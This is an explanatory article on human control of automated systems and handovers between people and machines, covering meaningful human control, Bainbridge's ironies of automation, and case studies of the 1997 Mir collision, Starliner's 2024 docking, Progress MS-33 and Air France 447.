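# Direct human control and handovers in automated high-stakes systems

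## What it means for a person to be in control

Human control of an automated system is the share of the work that people keep once a machine can act by itself. A person may operate the controls, watch the machine and step in when it goes wrong, or approve its actions in advance. After an accident with an automated system, people often ask that a human stay in control, which can mean any of these jobs. The jobs require different knowledge and reflexes, and someone who does one well may be unable to do another. Handovers also matter because, while control is passing from one holder to the next, the equipment may respond to nobody or to the wrong person.

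### One task, three forms of control

Take a car on a city street, heading toward a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb. The car has to stop.

Under direct manual control, a person continuously moves the controls and the machine follows those movements. A driver stopping for a pedestrian must see them, judge the distance and closing speed, and know how the car brakes on that surface. The driver then presses the brake and keeps adjusting the pressure until the car stops. Drivers pick up most of the necessary knowledge as they drive, so after ten minutes on a wet road they already have a feel for the surface and the brakes.

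Under supervisory control, software does the braking while a person watches and can intervene. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), Sheridan and Hennessy defined supervisory control as the human activity of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) gives the home thermostat as an example of a controller that a person sets and then leaves alone, and notes that the operator of an industrial version can take back control by switching to manual. In the car, the supervisor has to notice when braking should have begun but hasn't, which is harder than seeing a pedestrian. That requires knowing the software's habits, such as how late it usually brakes, as well as the road. To intervene, the supervisor presses the same pedal as a driver would, but has to move a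 foot from the floor first.

Under approval, a person permits or refuses an action that the machine would carry out. Suppose a car sends a remote operator a picture and a request to stop in its lane. The operator must know what the car will do after a yes, a no, or silence, and must judge whether the picture leaves out anything important, such as a lorry close behind. The operator can approve or refuse only what the machine proposes. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the operator receives no request to stop.

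A person who operates equipment through electronics can still be controlling it directly rather than supervising it. In robot-assisted surgery, for example, the instruments usually reproduce the movements of the surgeon's hands, and the surgeon can override them in real time (Calvert, 2025, *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*).

### How control changes hands

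A handover is the passing of control from one holder to another, and it comes in four kinds.

- **Machine to person.** The automation reaches a limit or fails, and the person gets the controls back, often learning of the handover and of the trouble behind it in the same instant.
- **Person to machine.** A driver switches the automation on. The typical danger is a false belief afterwards, either that the automation is running when it is not or that it covers more of the task than it does.
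- **Machine to machine.** One automated subsystem yields to another, as when emergency braking cuts in over cruise control. No human reflexes come into it, but both subsystems need the same record of which one commands, and a person watching needs to know it too.
- **Station to station.** The equipment stays as it was, but its commands now come from a different console, desk or seat, and whatever positions the controls have at the new station begin to count.

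*A review and framework of Control Authority Transitions in automated driving* sorts transfers of control by who initiates them and who is in control afterwards. A driver who grabs the wheel and a driver who has to take over from failing software both end up driving, but only the first chose when to take over. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* distinguishes transitions of monitoring from transitions of control. For example, a driver might have to start watching the road while the car continues to steer.

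When two parties disagree about who has control, either nobody steers, because each believes the other is doing it, or both steer and their commands conflict. Pilots guard against this with a spoken exchange in which one announces taking control and the other confirms it. Similarly, a car can keep steering until it detects the driver's force on the wheel. If the driver never takes the wheel, the car needs a safe fallback state that it can enter without help and remain in without causing harm. This may be a stop at the roadside, but an aircraft in flight has no comparably convenient option.

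### Authority and ability

Control authority belongs to whoever's commands the equipment follows at a given moment. A switch can transfer it instantly, but the ability to use it takes longer to transfer because it consists of perception, skill, information, working tools and enough time. For example, a driver asleep at the wheel of a car in manual mode has full authority but no ability to use it.

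A rule from research on cooperation between drivers and automation is that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues relate human control to these same concepts in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*. The rule conflicts with a popular design principle that the human must always have final authority over the automation. Inagaki and Sheridan hold that this principle is right in some contexts and wrong in others, because people have limited capabilities, and they argue for letting the machine initiate a transfer of authority. If a driver cannot react in time to avoid hitting a pedestrian, reserving the decision for the driver does not protect the pedestrian.

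### Tracking and tracing

So far "control" has meant influence over equipment. Meaningful human control is a more demanding notion, which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that a person who understands the system be answerable for what it does. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gave the notion a philosophical basis by adapting John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control an action when the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper derives two conditions from this theory, and a system must meet both.

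Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that failed this test. It seemed to separate wolves from huskies very well until researchers found that it relied on the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A car that had learned to stop for painted crossings rather than for pedestrians, because pedestrians usually stand on them, would have the same defect, and people might not notice until someone crossed elsewhere.

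Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system who can understand its capabilities and possible effects, and who also understands that others may rightly hold them accountable for those effects. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes how this breaks down in dual-mode cars, which either a person or software can drive. The manufacturer knows the software's limits but shifts responsibility to the driver through the terms and conditions. The driver accepts the responsibility but overestimates the car or their own readiness to take back control. Neither has both kinds of understanding, so the requirement is not met.

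A weakness of the tracking condition is that it does not settle whose reasons count. They may belong to an operator, a designer or a legislator, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system could be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad end. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* argues that the system must track normative reasons, which are considerations that actually count for or against an action. For example, a passenger late for a train may want the car to run a red light. A car that did so would be responding to a human wish, but this hardly seems like the kind of control people want.

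For an engineer, both conditions are rather abstract. A group of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers has translated them into four practical properties:

1. The system has an explicit domain of use and stays inside it. The domain covers where it can work and also where it morally ought to work.
2. People and machine have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits, including who has control at the moment.
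3. People have the ability and authority to match the responsibility that falls on them.
4. Explicit links join each action of the machine to decisions by people who know they are responsible. An investigator can follow them back from an outcome, and a designer can look forward along them from a choice.

Each property is a matter of degree. The group regards all four as necessary but not sufficient. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) is a recent attempt to apply the underlying account to vehicle design.

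### Can there be control with nobody at the controls?

Neither tracking nor tracing requires a person to operate the system directly, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven state that a person can be in control without directly controlling the system from close by in space and time. One of their examples is a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Planners could keep it under meaningful human control by giving automated vehicles their own lanes, so that it never meets a cyclist. The people exercising control would then be the planners and designers, who did their work months earlier.

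Mecacci and Santoni de Sio make the same point with a scheme from traffic psychology that divides driving into three levels, which are planning the trip, choosing manoeuvres, and operating the wheel and pedals. Software can take over the lower levels while a person still plans the trip. But they warn that merely choosing the destination amounts to holding "very loose reins". In their account, the car can still be under human control because it also responds to the intentions of designers, policy-makers and society at large.

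The conditions for control can also fail when a person is present. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) describes an early argument from the weapons debate that someone who presses a button because a computer indicates they should, without understanding the situation, has no control in any substantial sense.

Critics reply that without an operator who can act, the two conditions are empty. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell, whose view Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report and reject, require a human decision close in time to each attack. Calvert describes a related position, that a human must serve as a fail-safe as well as bear accountability. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, do not require constant operation, but they want people to understand the system and have effective ways to correct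 it in time. The worry is that a designer's reasons enter the machine before the event. If the designer did not foresee the event, tracing may lead to a well-informed and conscientious person who can do nothing about it.

Defenders answer that tracing does more than find someone to blame, because it requires the chain to include people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. That is a fair answer for foreseeable harm. For unforeseen harm, the critics seem to have the stronger argument, but only if the operator could really have intervened, which is partly a question of arithmetic.

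### The time budget

The time budget is the time between the first usable warning and the last moment at which action still helps. A person can make a difference only if

*time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + response time of the equipment < time available*

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a pedestrian comes into view 60 metres ahead. Full braking slows the car by 6 metres per second every second, so it needs 18.75 metres to stop. That leaves 41.25 metres before full braking must begin, which the car covers in 2.75 seconds.

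| Seconds (invented) | Driver | Supervisor | Remote approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Understand | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Decide | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Act | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Equipment responds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **1.5** | **3.3** | **6.0** |
| **Available** | **2.75** | **2.75** | **2.75** |

The driver stops with room to spare. The supervisor first waits a second to see whether the software will brake, and hits the pedestrian at about 36 km/h. The remote approver is still reading when the car reaches the pedestrian. A supervisor could avoid the delay by braking as early as a driver would, but would then override the software at every crossing, which defeats the purpose of having it.

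Designers can change the right-hand side of the inequality. At 48 km/h the supervisor just succeeds, and at 18 km/h the approver has more than 11 seconds. Designers can also have the car stop by itself and ask permission to move off again, so that a slow approver causes some traffic delay but no deaths.

Some failures allow no such adjustment. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered breakdowns that develop within a few seconds and without warning, as in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor. She concluded that these need a reliable automatic response, however expensive, and that the plant should not be built if no such response is available and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

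### Bainbridge's ironies

Automation itself lengthens the human terms in the inequality. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made this the core of the argument in a paper about process plants and flight decks.

The designer regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which tends to be the hard part, and must also monitor the rest and take over when it fails. Automation also removes the daily work through which operators used to learn their trade. A practiced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skills, especially timing, fade without use, so a veteran who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. Operators are usually asked to take over because something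 is already wrong, when the job needs more skill than average.

Automation erodes operators' knowledge as well as their skill. People retrieve from memory what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves largely by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge noted a worry that the automated plants of her day were relying on the experience of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing right now and where it is heading. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but someone who must take over at once has no time to do so.

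An operator is unlikely to avoid this by watching closely. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not pay effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happened. Alarms help, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. The computer is used because it decides faster and on more data than a person could, so the person cannot check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

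Engineers say a supervisor is out of the loop when they have lost track of what the system is doing or lost practice at doing it themselves. A supervisor who has lost track needs time and good displays to catch up, but extra time does little to help one who has lost practice. To keep supervisors in practice, Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where that was impossible, practice on a simulator, which has to be very realistic if the task demands fast and accurate reactions. However, supervisors cannot use a simulator to rehearse faults that nobody has anticipated.

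Automation can still improve on manual control. Bainbridge cites experiments in which people controlled a single simple loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating human control and point out that a self-driving car does not get drunk. Bainbridge's argument concerns only systems in which the machine does the work and a person serves as its backup. The better the machine, the less often that person gets to practise, so she suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

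## Spacecraft docking: manual control as the backup

Progress is an uncrewed Russian cargo ship that carries food, fuel and water to space stations. It normally docks by itself while a cosmonaut inside the station watches, ready to take over by remote control. This is the kind of backup job that worried Bainbridge, because cosmonauts rarely have to do it during a real docking. When they have, the results have ranged from a docking a few minutes late to a collision that punctured the hull of the space station Mir.

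### How a Progress docks

Both spacecraft circle the Earth at more than seven kilometres per second, but docking depends on their speed relative to each other. The range is the distance between them, and the range rate is how fast that distance changes. The approaching ship has to bring the range down to zero very slowly while staying lined up with the docking port.

A radar system called Kurs normally guides a Progress ship's approach. Behind the Black's *Progress docks with ISS* explains that the system's antennas determine the ship's distance and location. The ship fires its thrusters to correct its course.

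The manual backup is TORU, whose name comes from the Russian for "teleoperator control mode". It gives a cosmonaut in the station direct manual control of the ship, even when the ship is kilometres away. *Collision in Space*, Ellis's analysis of the Mir accident from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes how it works. The cosmonaut uses one hand controller to move the ship forward, back, sideways, up or down, and another to turn it. A radio link carries the commands to the ship's thrusters, and a camera on the ship sends back the view ahead. As the ship approaches, the cosmonaut sees the station they are sitting in grow larger on a screen.

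The radio link adds a delay of less than a second, which is enough to make a new pilot overcorrect. The American astronaut Ed Lu described the problem in a letter from the International Space Station, published by SpaceRef. When he first tried TORU in a simulator at Star City, the cosmonaut training centre near Moscow, he would fire a jet, see nothing happen, and hold the joystick a fraction of a second longer until the ship responded. By then he had pushed too hard and had to correct in the opposite direction, so the ship swung back and forth. In space nothing slows a ship between firings, so the pilot has to cancel any excess push with an opposite one. Pilots have to learn to make small inputs and wait for the result.

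During a normal docking, the cosmonaut at the TORU controls only supervises. In *A Letter Home from Mir*, Wolf (1997) described a commander whose hands were "lightly poised" on the sticks while the computer flew the ship in. Cosmonauts still supervise dockings, and NASA's *Cosmonauts Ivan Vagner and Alexey Ovchinin inside the Zvezda service module* (2025) shows two of them monitoring an automatic docking from the TORU panel.

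Sometimes the supervisor has to take over. In November 2000 a Progress cargo ship came within 300 feet (about 90 metres) of the International Space Station, but its automatic system failed to lock on. Yuri Gidzenko docked it with a joystick almost an hour late, according to the Associated Press report *Cosmonaut Docks Cargo Ship by Remote Control* (2000).

Gidzenko was using TORU at the kind of distance it was meant for. Mir's flight rules required crews to abandon a docking if Kurs failed more than a kilometre out. In earlier TORU dockings, cosmonauts had taken over within 200 metres of the station.

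### Mir, June 1997

Russia had a financial reason to try TORU from farther away. Kurs equipment now came from Ukraine, and its price was rising. Each Progress carried a Kurs set, which burned up with the ship after it delivered its cargo. If cosmonauts could fly the ships in from a long distance, Russia could stop buying Kurs. Controllers in Moscow therefore asked Mir's commander, Vasily Tsibliev, to test TORU at long range.

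The first test, on 4 March 1997, nearly ended in a collision. Tsibliev took control at a range of 8 kilometres, but the picture from the ship's camera did not appear on his monitor. He broke off the docking and steered the ship clear using what he and his crewmates could see through the windows. They guessed it had missed them by between 30 and 200 metres. One suspected cause of the missing picture was interference from the Kurs radar. For the next attempt, with the cargo ship Progress M-34, the controllers had Kurs switched off.

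That removed a possible source of interference, but also the radar's measurements of range and range rate. The Stafford Task Force–Utkin Advisory Expert Council Joint Commission's *International Space Station Phase 1 Program Joint Final Report* (1999), written by American and Russian experts, says the test was meant to find out whether a manual docking could be completed without these data. Two crewmates, Aleksandr Lazutkin and the American Michael Foale, waited at the windows with handheld lasers to measure the ship's distance, but they could not see the ship when the measurements would have been useful.

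Tsibliev had to judge the range by comparing the size of Mir's image with a grid on his screen. The camera pointed down at the station, with moving clouds behind it, and he later said that Mir "looked very similar to the clouds below it", according to NASA's *Collision and Recovery*.

Tsibliev was a former military jet pilot with a reputation as one of the best TORU operators, but he was out of practice. According to Ellis, he had last trained on a TORU simulator four months before the collision, while the Joint Commission says the crew had gone five and a half months without any simulated rendezvous or docking. Mir had no simulator to practise on, and the one on the ground had not reproduced the moving background of Earth and clouds. Tsibliev was also tired, with two days of rest in four months of fires, coolant leaks and power failures.

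On 25 June he took control at about 6 kilometres. The plan called for a closing speed of 5 metres per second, but the ship was approaching at an estimated 6.5. Controllers had told him to save fuel, which discouraged him from braking early. He realised the ship was too fast only when it was about 250 metres away, roughly a minute before impact. He braked continuously and tried to steer past the station, but the ship hit Mir's Spektr module at about 3 metres per second.

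A rough estimate from these figures is that Tsibliev began braking about 20 seconds too late. If the braking was steady, the ship must have been moving at about 5.3 metres per second when braking began, and would have needed about 365 metres to stop. The Joint Commission found that the braking engines also delivered less thrust than they should have.

Air began to leak from the station, and the crew had an estimated 28 minutes before they would have to abandon it. They cut and disconnected the cables that ran through Spektr's hatch and sealed off the module after about 11 minutes. Mir survived but lost 35% of its electrical power.

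Simulations after the crash showed many ways Tsibliev could have avoided the collision, including doing nothing. Planners had aimed the ship about a kilometre behind the station to allow a safety margin. Ellis therefore counts the final manoeuvres among the immediate causes, along with the high initial speed and its late discovery.

The Joint Commission found no single root cause for the crash and listed failures in the test's planning and safety review. Its American co-chairman, the former astronaut Thomas Stafford, blamed decisions on the ground rather than crew error, according to Aviation Week's *Cosmonauts not to blame for Progress collision, Stafford says*.

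Other cosmonauts later attempted a similar approach in the TORU simulator. Some missed the docking target and others hit the station. The only one who braked successfully did so partly by ignoring the instructions. Many of the simulations gave the ship an unbalanced load that made it harder to fly than the real one, which weakens this evidence. Still, the results suggest that Tsibliev's task was difficult even for people with the right training.

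### Judging speed from a camera image

Even a sharp picture would have been a poor speedometer. An object looks about twice as big at half the distance, so a pilot who knows the true width of the station can work out the range from the number of grid squares it covers. To get the speed, the pilot has to do this twice and compare:

*closing speed = (first range − second range) ÷ time between readings*

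Suppose the ship is 600 metres away, and a minute later it is 480 metres away, so its true closing speed is 2 metres per second. Now suppose the pilot misreads each range by 10%.

| Error in the two readings | First range | Second range | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 m | 480 m | 2.0 m/s |
| Both 10% low | 540 m | 432 m | 1.8 m/s |
| First 10% low, second 10% high | 540 m | 528 m | 0.2 m/s |
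| First 10% high, second 10% low | 660 m | 432 m | 3.8 m/s |

The difference between the two ranges is small compared with the ranges themselves. If the pilot misreads them by 60 and 48 metres in the same direction, the errors mostly cancel out and the speed estimate is still usable. If the errors are in opposite directions, they add up to 108 metres when the true difference is only 120, and the pilot may believe that the ship has almost stopped or that it is approaching at nearly twice its real speed.

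Opposite errors could easily arise on Mir. The station's apparent width depended on the camera's viewing angle, so a change of angle between readings could look like a change in distance. The Joint Commission blamed this effect and the screen's limited resolution for errors in both range and range rate.

A pilot can reduce the error by waiting longer between readings. After two minutes the ship in the example is 360 metres away, and the same opposite errors as in the third row give readings of 540 and 396 metres. The estimate improves to 1.2 metres per second, but the ship has moved another 120 metres closer, leaving less room to brake. A more accurate instrument avoids this trade-off. With opposite errors of only 1%, the pilot would get about 1.8 metres per second after one minute.

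The picture is even less informative at long range. Mir's image would have grown by about 5% in the first minute at the planned 5 metres per second, and by about 7% at the actual 6.5. Tsibliev would have had to spot the difference on a blurry screen with clouds moving behind the station. He also had to keep turning the ship to hold Mir in view, which shifted the image much as a sideways drift would. Firing the thrusters to turn could also add to the ship's forward speed.

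The closing speed itself may have been manageable. A conservative American guideline limits it to 0.1% of the range per second, or 0.25 metres per second at 250 metres. Ellis notes that trained operators should be able to handle approaches as fast as the one planned for Mir, provided they know their speed.

### Starliner, June 2024

In June 2024 the American astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams were flying Boeing's Starliner capsule to the International Space Station on its first test with a crew. They had a good view of the station, but the capsule's thrusters were failing.

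Starliner has 28 small manoeuvring thrusters around its service module, the section behind the crew capsule. Together they let a pilot turn the spacecraft about three axes and move it along each of them, which engineers call six-degree-of-freedom control. Berger's interview with both astronauts, *Starliner's flight to the space station was far wilder*, includes Wilmore's account of how this control broke down.

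Two thrusters shut down as Starliner approached a point about 260 metres from the station. Wilmore then took manual control. Berger writes that the thruster trouble forced him to, but Boeing's *CFT Commander Rates Starliner Handling of Manual Flying Tests* (2024) describes about an hour of manual flying that day as one of the mission's demonstrations. A third and then a fourth thruster shut down while he was flying.

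Wilmore could still turn the spacecraft and hold it roughly in position, though it responded sluggishly, but he could not move it forward. Starliner was also slightly below the station, and because lower orbits are faster, it tended to drift away. NASA's investigation, quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*, found that without forward control, Starliner could not dock until some of the thrusters recovered. Control of where the nose pointed had also deteriorated. Williams said the spacecraft would have aborted the approach automatically if the nose had swung too far from the station.

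Better flying could not solve this. Wilmore told Barber (2025) that Starliner has a backup mode that connects the hand controllers directly to the thrusters. Such a mode can help when a flight computer malfunctions, but it cannot restore the thrust a damaged thruster has lost.

Mission Control in Houston proposed resetting the thrusters, which required Wilmore to take his hands off the controls. He was reluctant because he had spent years developing Starliner's manual approach with a NASA rendezvous officer and felt he was the best person to fly it. When the spacecraft seemed stable enough, he called "Hands off." Controllers overrode the flight computer and fired the four thrusters that had shut down, and two of them worked again.

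Then a fifth thruster failed. Wilmore kept flying manually, then released the controls a second time, and ground controllers recovered all but one of the failed thrusters. He had to decide whether to return control to the automation for the final approach. In earlier simulations he had warned the flight directors that he might refuse, because he did not want to give up a working mode without knowing he could get it back. With only one thruster still out, he agreed, and Starliner docked automatically.

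Wilmore kept the spacecraft near the station, ground controllers restored the thrusters, and the computer completed the docking. Each step depended on someone giving up control at the right moment. The thruster resets also depended on a radio link that Williams feared they might lose.

NASA considered whether manual piloting had worn out the thrusters and found that it "did not specifically contribute" to the shutdowns, according to SpaceQ (2026), a Canadian space news site. The onboard software had turned the thrusters off after detecting faults. NASA's most probable explanation is that propellant partly vaporised before it reached them and that a Teflon part bulged inside their valves and restricted the flow. It also lists the mechanical demand created by the guidance system's firing commands, so heavy use of the thrusters may have mattered. Wilmore's account is consistent with the finding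 on manual piloting, since the first two thrusters shut down before he took over.

Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024) describes a ground test in which engineers fired a new thruster in more than 1,000 pulses to simulate the flight to the space station, including the manual flying.

The early public accounts made the approach sound easier than it was. In July 2024 Boeing reported that Wilmore was impressed by the handling even with five thrusters offline. By spring 2025 he was describing the controls as so sluggish that "it is not the same spacecraft." His later account fits NASA's findings better. In February 2026 NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, citing the loss of manoeuvrability near the station and the financial damage. By then NASA had brought Starliner back empty and the astronauts had returned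 on another spacecraft.

### Progress MS-33, March 2026

The next manual docking was uneventful. Progress MS-33, which NASA calls Progress 94, launched on 22 March 2026, and one of its two Kurs antennas then failed to unfold. The International Space Station crew had two days to prepare.

The automation still flew most of the approach. According to NASA's *Cargo Headed to Station, Week Begins with Science Prep and Maintenance* (2026), the ship was to fly itself to within 200 metres of the station, where a cosmonaut would take over. The Russian news article *Progress MS-33 Truck Successfully Docked to the ISS Manually* (2026) reports that it stopped at about 180 metres before the handover. The station's commander, Sergey Kud-Sverchkov, then docked it using TORU on 24 March, according to NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026). He finished about six minutes behind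 schedule, based on the times in Zak's *Progress MS-33 to re-supply ISS*.

The short distance made the job much easier than Tsibliev's. A pilot who misjudges the range by 10% is off by 20 metres at 200 metres, but by 600 metres at 6 kilometres, where Tsibliev took over.

Kud-Sverchkov had also practised the day before the docking, when he and the flight engineer Sergei Mikaev set up TORU and completed a training session. In Reuters' *Russian space craft antenna problem forces manual docking with ISS* (2026), the Russian space agency Roscosmos said that cosmonauts regularly practise manual approaches, and Kud-Sverchkov said that they had rehearsed what to do in abnormal situations.

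After the Mir collision, the Joint Commission had asked for much of this. It recommended a TORU simulator on board the station, ground simulators with a realistic background, and a flight engineer to support the commander in every manual docking. The experts also wanted crews to have laser rangefinders and a display of range and range rate. They advised against any routine long-range manual approach without those data, but accepted TORU for the last stretch, where it had proved controllable.

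### What a manual backup can replace

A pilot who takes over a docking approach replaces the computer's decisions with their own. The pilot still needs measurements to guide those decisions and thrusters to maneuver, and the manual backup may share either of these with the automated system.

| | Mir, 1997 | Starliner, 2024 | Progress MS-33, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Camera image and grid, without range or speed data | Working view of the station | Camera view from about 200 m |
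| Thrusters | Working, but with weak braking | No forward motion until the ground recovered some | No reported failures |
| Practice | 4 to 5½ months earlier | Extra simulator time during a launch delay in May | The day before |
| Way to abort | Fly past, if the pilot noticed the speed in time | Retreat, using the same unreliable thrusters | Ship stopped before the handover |

TORU was a suitable backup for the failure on MS-33 because its camera and radio link did not depend on the broken antenna. On Mir, Tsibliev had the same camera and link but needed the radar's measurements, so switching off the radar weakened the backup as well as the automation. Starliner's pilot and computer used the same thrusters. Another pilot or a second set of controls would not have helped on Mir or Starliner, but a separate rangefinder would have helped Tsibliev.

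Practice also has limits. Wilmore flew back to Houston for more simulator time when a valve problem delayed the launch, but he had never rehearsed losing four thrusters that pushed in the same direction. His training still helped, because he understood the system well enough to work out which movements he had left, but he could not know from it how the spacecraft would keep its balance with so many thrusters gone. Preparing for an unexpected failure seems to require learning how the machine works as well as practising the usual manoeuvres.

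A safe way to abort is hard to guarantee. Starliner's flight rules required it to leave after the early thruster failures, but flight directors waived the rules. NASA's investigators later endorsed the decision to continue, because backing away for another attempt or returning to Earth at once could have made the thruster problems worse and put the astronauts in more danger. Wilmore doubted at the time that the crew could get home.

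That judgement still relies partly on hindsight, since the resets worked. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, praised the controllers and crew but acknowledged that the mission could have ended very differently if the thrusters had not come back. The people on the station were also at risk, and the rules had been written to keep a spacecraft in that condition away from them.

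## Air France 447: when the autopilot hands over to the pilots

The pilots of Air France flight 447 had no warning that they would have to take over, whereas the crew that docked Progress MS-33 by hand had two days to prepare. On the night of 1 June 2009 their Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice probably blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was entering a stall. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the handover, killing all 228 people on board.

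Search teams took two years to find the flight recorders. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, used them to reconstruct the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

### From cruise to stall

An airliner works out its speed using pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that catch the oncoming air. The faster the aircraft flies, the higher the pressure in the tube. The A330 has three probes, heated to keep out ice. Flight 447 flew into ice crystals, which probably collected in the tubes faster than the heaters could clear them. The pressure dropped, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, although the aircraft had hardly slowed.

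The autopilot and the autothrust, which sets engine power, both need at least two matching sources of air data, so they disconnected. The flight control computers also rejected the speeds, which changed how the aircraft responded to its pilots. On an A330 the pilot moves a small side-stick, and computers translate the movement into positions of the control surfaces using a set of rules called a control law. Under normal law the computers limit the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the airflow separates from the wing and much of the lift disappears, which is called a stall. The limit prevents a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Flight 447 switched to alternate law, which replaces this limit with a stall warning.

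| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Autopilot disconnects, and the copilot in the right seat takes the controls |
| 5 s | A stall warning sounds briefly |
| 11 s | The other copilot calls out the loss of speeds and the change of control law |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display recovers and shows 223 knots |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns from his rest break |
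| 1 min 40 s | The stall warning stops, with the aircraft deep in a stall |
| 4 min 23 s | Impact |

The copilot at the controls was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours. His colleague in the left seat had more than twice as many, but the captain had implicitly left the younger man in charge. In the first two seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right by itself. The flying pilot corrected by moving the stick sideways almost from stop to stop, and also pulled it back. Within about ten seconds the nose had risen to 11 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft was soon climbing at 6,000 to 7,000 feet per minute.

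An A330 at 35,000 feet cannot sustain such a climb on engine power, so it pays for height with speed. Leaving out thrust and drag, the speed after a climb of height *h* is

*v₂ = √(v₁² − 2gh)*

At Mach 0.8 the true airspeed is about 237 metres per second. A climb of 3,000 feet (914 metres), roughly what Flight 447 gained, would reduce it to about 196. Lift varies with the square of speed, so at the same angle of attack the wing would produce only 68% as much, and the thinner air at 38,000 feet would reduce that by another eighth. The wing would then need a larger angle of attack to support the aircraft. In cruise, the normal angle is about 1.5 degrees below the one that triggers the stall warning.

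The second copilot noticed the climb and told the flying pilot several times to go down. The flying pilot agreed and lowered the nose somewhat, but never enough to stop climbing. When the stall warning returned, he set maximum thrust and pulled back again, when he should have pushed the nose down. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and then fell at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still pointing up.

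### The stall warning that stopped

Vanes on the fuselage measure the angle of attack, and they need enough airflow to give a valid reading. Airbus therefore designed the system to ignore them when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, which prevents false alarms. On Flight 447, the angle of attack passed 40 degrees, the speed readings became invalid, and the stall warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled.

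About half a minute later the flying pilot pushed forward. The angle of attack decreased, the speeds became valid again, and the stall warning came back. Judging by the sound alone, anyone would have concluded that pushing forward caused the problem. The BEA holds that the warning's repeated starting and stopping confused the captain, who had missed the beginning of the sequence. It is unknown whether this also influenced the flying pilot.

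Nobody in the cockpit mentioned a stall. An alarm for leaving the assigned altitude had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning, so the pilots may not have noticed the stall warning. Or they may have heard it but not believed it. Many pilots thought an Airbus could not stall, which was true only under normal law. The flying pilot seems to have feared the aircraft was going too fast, since he said "I have the impression we have speed", reduced the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

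The flight director, which displays two bars that show a pilot where to steer, may have encouraged the wrong response. The bars vanished when the speed readings differed, but the system remained on, so they reappeared whenever two readings matched. Just before the long stall warning, they came back in a new mode with a target climb rate of 1,400 feet per minute. The BEA thinks the pilot probably tried to follow them. The procedure for unreliable speed requires crews to switch the flight director off for this reason, but the crew never started that procedure.

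### What the pilots took over

The computers correctly stopped using the bad data. On the 737 MAX, by contrast, software kept moving the controls because of a faulty sensor. The problem on Flight 447 was what the computers passed to the pilots and how they passed it.

The handover was immediate, and the copilots had to respond to a roll to the right before either could know why the autopilot had disconnected. Long-haul pilots in cruise mostly attend to weather, fuel and navigation. The BEA considers the copilots' initial surprise normal for any crew.

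The fault that disabled the autopilot also deprived the pilots of reliable speed readings. The aircraft also handled differently. In alternate law, moving the stick sideways moved the roll controls directly, while moving it fore and aft worked much as before, so a pilot in turbulence had to keep correcting the roll but could mostly leave the pitch alone. The pilot flying made large inputs in both roll and pitch, and the BEA suggests he may have had difficulty adjusting to the difference.

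The crew also had to determine for themselves what still worked. Their message screen listed consequences, such as the disconnected autopilot and the lost protections, but no message identified the rejected speed data as the common cause, even though one of the monitoring functions that triggered the change of control law was designed specifically to detect several blocked probes. The screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have added to the fear of overspeed. The engines ran normally, and the pilots could still read the nose angle. A suitable combination of nose angle and thrust keeps an airliner at a safe speed without any speed reading.

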